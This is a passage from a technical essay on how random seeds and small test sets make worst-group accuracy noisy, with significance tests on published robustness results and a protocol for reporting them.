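A seed that gives a high test score may have produced a better model, or one that happens to do well on the images in that test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) separates these possibilities using 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. After 64 epochs, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points in test accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The estimated standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy was 0.03 points.

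For two-class problems, Jordan also derives a simple approximation for the variance between runs on a fixed test set:

$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{\text{error rate}}{2m}$$

For a two-class task, the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs is about √(error / 2n), where n is the number of test images. This holds if the runs hardly differ in true accuracy and are well calibrated as a group, meaning that about 30% of the images that 30% of runs call "cat" really are cats. ERM's average error on MetaShift is about 27% on 460 images, which gives a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The thirteen ± figures for average accuracy on MetaShift have a root mean square of 1.3 points. If they are standard deviations, the small test set could account for all of the variation in average accuracy between runs.

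The same formula shows how unreliable a small validation set is. With 81 images and 27% error, the standard deviation is 4.1 points. If a developer tried 16 equally good settings, the best would score about 7 points above their average by luck alone.

Jordan found an exception for test sets that are shifted from the training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs but 0.26 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which differs greatly from the training data. Accuracy also varied much more on two other shifted test sets, and Jordan does not know why. FMoW's later images and MetaShift's shelves are also shifted from their training data, so some seeds may produce models that really are better on them. The calibration assumption may fail there too, so the MetaShift figures above are only rough guides.

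The effect of the seed also depends on the measure, so a stable average accuracy is no evidence that another measure is stable. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that the spread in accuracy did not shrink after training had converged. On ImageNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.1 points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which small changes provably cannot alter the prediction.

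### Why the lowest group score is biased downwards

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of several noisy scores, and a minimum tends to select whichever group had bad luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy on MetaShift is 70% for both cats and dogs. In some test sets the cats will score lower by chance and in others the dogs will, but the reported figure is always the lower one. With two groups of equal true accuracy and standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the expected minimum is about

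$$p-\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\pi}}$$

If a model's true accuracy is 70% on both cats and dogs, the lower of its two measured accuracies on 201 cats and 259 dogs will average 68.3%, which is 1.7 points too low. This bias grows with the number of groups. If all groups have the same true accuracy and the same standard error σ, it is 0.56σ for two groups, 1.03σ for four and 1.16σ for five. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image datasets with 400 groups each, for which the bias would be almost 3σ. They propose tuning hyperparameters by the several worst groups instead of the single worst, and report that this improved final worst-group accuracy when there were many groups.

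The bias almost disappears if one group is clearly the worst. In ERM's results on FMoW's later images, Africa is 23 points below the next region, so another region will hardly ever come last by chance. The bias therefore mostly affects methods that even out accuracy across groups, and slightly understates their advantage over ERM. For DISC on MetaShift, it is only about 0.2 points, based on the class accuracies calculated earlier (73.5% for dogs and 78.1% for cats).

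Worst-group accuracy is biased downward if researchers take the minimum in each run and then average, however many runs they use. Suppose one run scores 60% on cats and 70% on dogs, and the next scores 70% on cats and 60% on dogs. The mean of the two minima is 60%, but the mean accuracy is 65% for both animals. Averaging each group's accuracy over the runs before taking the minimum removes most of the bias that comes from seeds, but not the bias that comes from the test images.

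Measures of the gap between groups have the opposite bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that noise makes groups look more unequal than they are. For the variance between K groups with true accuracies μ_k and standard errors σ_k, the expected value is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

The measured variance would therefore be positive even if the true accuracies were identical. The standard deviation between groups, which Bell and colleagues use to judge benchmarks, is inflated for the same reason.

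Bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the test images to get a confidence interval, doesn't solve this problem. Lum and colleagues show that it adds further noise, so the intervals miss the true value more often than they should. In their example with census data, the differences between groups were significant under the usual measures but not under a corrected one.

### Which differences in the 2023 table survive

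Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that both methods vary equally. It divides the difference by its standard error. With k runs per method and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/k}},\qquad \nu=\frac{(k-1)(s_1^2+s_2^2)^2}{s_1^4+s_2^4}$$

The degrees of freedom, ν, measure how much information the runs provide about the spread. With three runs per method, ν is between 2 and 4, so t must be much larger than the usual threshold of 1.96 to be significant.

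On MetaShift, GroupDRO scored 66.0 ± 3.8% and ERM 62.1 ± 4.8%. If the margins are standard deviations over three runs, the 3.9-point difference has a standard error of √((3.8² + 4.8²)/3), or 3.5 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by 3.9 points or more about a third of the time (t = 1.1, 3.8 degrees of freedom, p = 0.34). The 95% confidence interval for GroupDRO's lead runs from about −6 to 14 points.

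The table gives the results of the same test for other worst-group scores in *Discover and Cure*. It also shows the results if the margins are standard errors, which would divide every t by √3.

| Comparison | Lead | t (± as standard deviation) | p | t (± as standard error) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO over ERM, Waterbirds | 26.9 | 21.2 | 0.0002 | 12.3 | 0.0009 |
| GroupDRO over ERM, MetaShift | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
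| ERM over GroupDRO, FMoW | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| DISC over GroupDRO, MetaShift | 7.5 | 3.2 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| DISC over ERM, MetaShift | 11.4 | 3.9 | 0.046 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| DISC over ERM with augmentation, FMoW | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.85 |

DISC's lead over GroupDRO on MetaShift is just short of statistical significance. With only 2.5 degrees of freedom, t would have to exceed about 3.6, but it is 3.2. The confidence interval for the lead runs from about −1 to 16 points. DISC is probably better than GroupDRO on this dataset, but three runs leave the size of its lead very uncertain. The calculation also leaves out variation from the choice of test images. If dogs are the worst group for both methods, that variation could add a standard error of up to about four points, or less if both methods tend to misclassify the same dogs.

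The figures for ERM and GroupDRO on FMoW match those of Koh and colleagues, who state that their margins are standard deviations, so the margins here are standard deviations too. With a p-value of 0.18, there is no good evidence that GroupDRO is worse than ERM on FMoW.

#### Allowing for multiple comparisons

Comparing twelve methods with ERM on three benchmarks takes 36 tests. Even if no method differed from ERM, about two tests would give a p-value below 0.05 on average. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0014. GroupDRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds is significant at this threshold under either reading of ±. No method differs significantly from ERM on MetaShift or FMoW at this threshold, even if the margins are standard deviations. The correction is strict, particularly with three runs, so the lack of a significant difference does not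 show that the methods are equal.

#### The Waterbirds lead in other studies

The t of 21 on Waterbirds is less reliable than it looks, because ERM's ±1.9 almost certainly reflects the size of the test set, not variation between seeds. Treating ±1.9 as a standard error is therefore more accurate and gives a t of 12. Even then, the two trained models differ by far more than the choice of test images can explain.

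Results from repeated training are less decisive. Yang and colleagues report 78.6 ± 1.0% for GroupDRO and 69.1 ± 4.7% for ERM, where the margins are standard deviations over three seeds. GroupDRO leads by 9.5 points, but the p-value is 0.07 (t = 3.4, 2.2 degrees of freedom). *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, which searched more widely for good settings, reports 87.1 ± 3.4% for GroupDRO and 85.5 ± 1.0% for ERM over five runs. If those margins are standard deviations, t is only 1.0, and if they are standard errors, it is lower.

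For the same two methods on the same dataset, the t-statistic ranges from 1 to 21 across papers. Little of that range comes from the random seed and most comes from how well each team tuned ERM, which a t-test within one table cannot detect.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A developer can work out the number of runs before starting. To detect a true difference of δ with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result) at the 5% level, each method needs about

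$$k=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

On MetaShift, ERM and GroupDRO have margins of 4.8 and 3.8 points, so a standard deviation of 4 points is realistic. Detecting a 3-point difference would then require about 28 runs per method (2 × 7.84 × 16/9). With three runs per method, the true difference would have to be about 12 points to be detected.

Fewer runs are enough when results vary less between runs. With a standard deviation of 1 point, four runs per method would usually detect a 3-point difference. But the leading methods on Waterbirds are often only 1 point apart, and detecting that difference would still take about 17 runs per method.

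Bouthillier and colleagues reach a similar number with a different method. They suggest calling method A meaningfully better than method B if A has at least a 75% chance of beating B when each is run once. Detecting this with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives takes 29 runs. Three pairs of runs are never enough, because A would win all three one time in eight even if the methods were equal.

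In their simulations, comparing single runs produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Comparing the difference between means over 50 runs with a fixed threshold, set to the size of a typical published improvement, missed about 90%. Their own test produced false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same seeds and data splits, then analysing the difference within each pair. For example, in the CelebA scaling experiments, Learning from Failure's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points before scaling and 4.1 points afterwards. If the two sets of scores were independent, the gain would have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, but Seo and Han measured the gain in each run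 and found a standard deviation of only 2.5 points.

Pairing did not reduce the variation in ERM's gain, which had a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 6.9 if the scores had been independent. The scores in each pair also came from the same trained network. Pairing would probably help less when comparing two different training methods, whose runs share only a seed.

### A reporting protocol

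These steps would let readers judge whether a gain in worst-group accuracy is larger than the noise:

1. Before training, name the main comparison, the dataset version and the smallest difference that would matter. Use a few pilot runs to estimate the standard deviation and calculate how many runs the comparison needs.
2. Tune ERM and every other method with the same number of trials, and publish the search ranges. State which group labels each method used for training and for model selection.
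3. Rerun the chosen settings with new seeds that change the data order, the initial parameters and any augmentation. Use the same seeds for every method, and report all of the runs. If there is enough computing time, repeat the hyperparameter search as well.
4. Publish each run's accuracy on every group, along with the number of test images in the group. Report the minimum of the groups' mean accuracies next to the mean of the minima, and state the weights behind any average.
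5. Say whether ± is a standard deviation or a standard error, how many runs it covers and what changed between them.
6. Publish the prediction for every test image, so that others can compare models on the images where they disagree.
7. Give a confidence interval for the difference between two methods that reflects both the runs and the test images. Calculate it for a group chosen in advance, such as waterbirds on land, because intervals for a minimum are unreliable.
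8. Correct for the number of comparisons, and highlight every method that the data cannot separate from the best one.
9. Mark results copied from other papers, and keep them out of significance tests unless the individual runs are available.
10. Repeat the main comparison on new splits where the data allow it. For Waterbirds, researchers can paste the birds onto new backgrounds, but for MetaShift they may need to collect more photographs of cats and dogs beside shelves.
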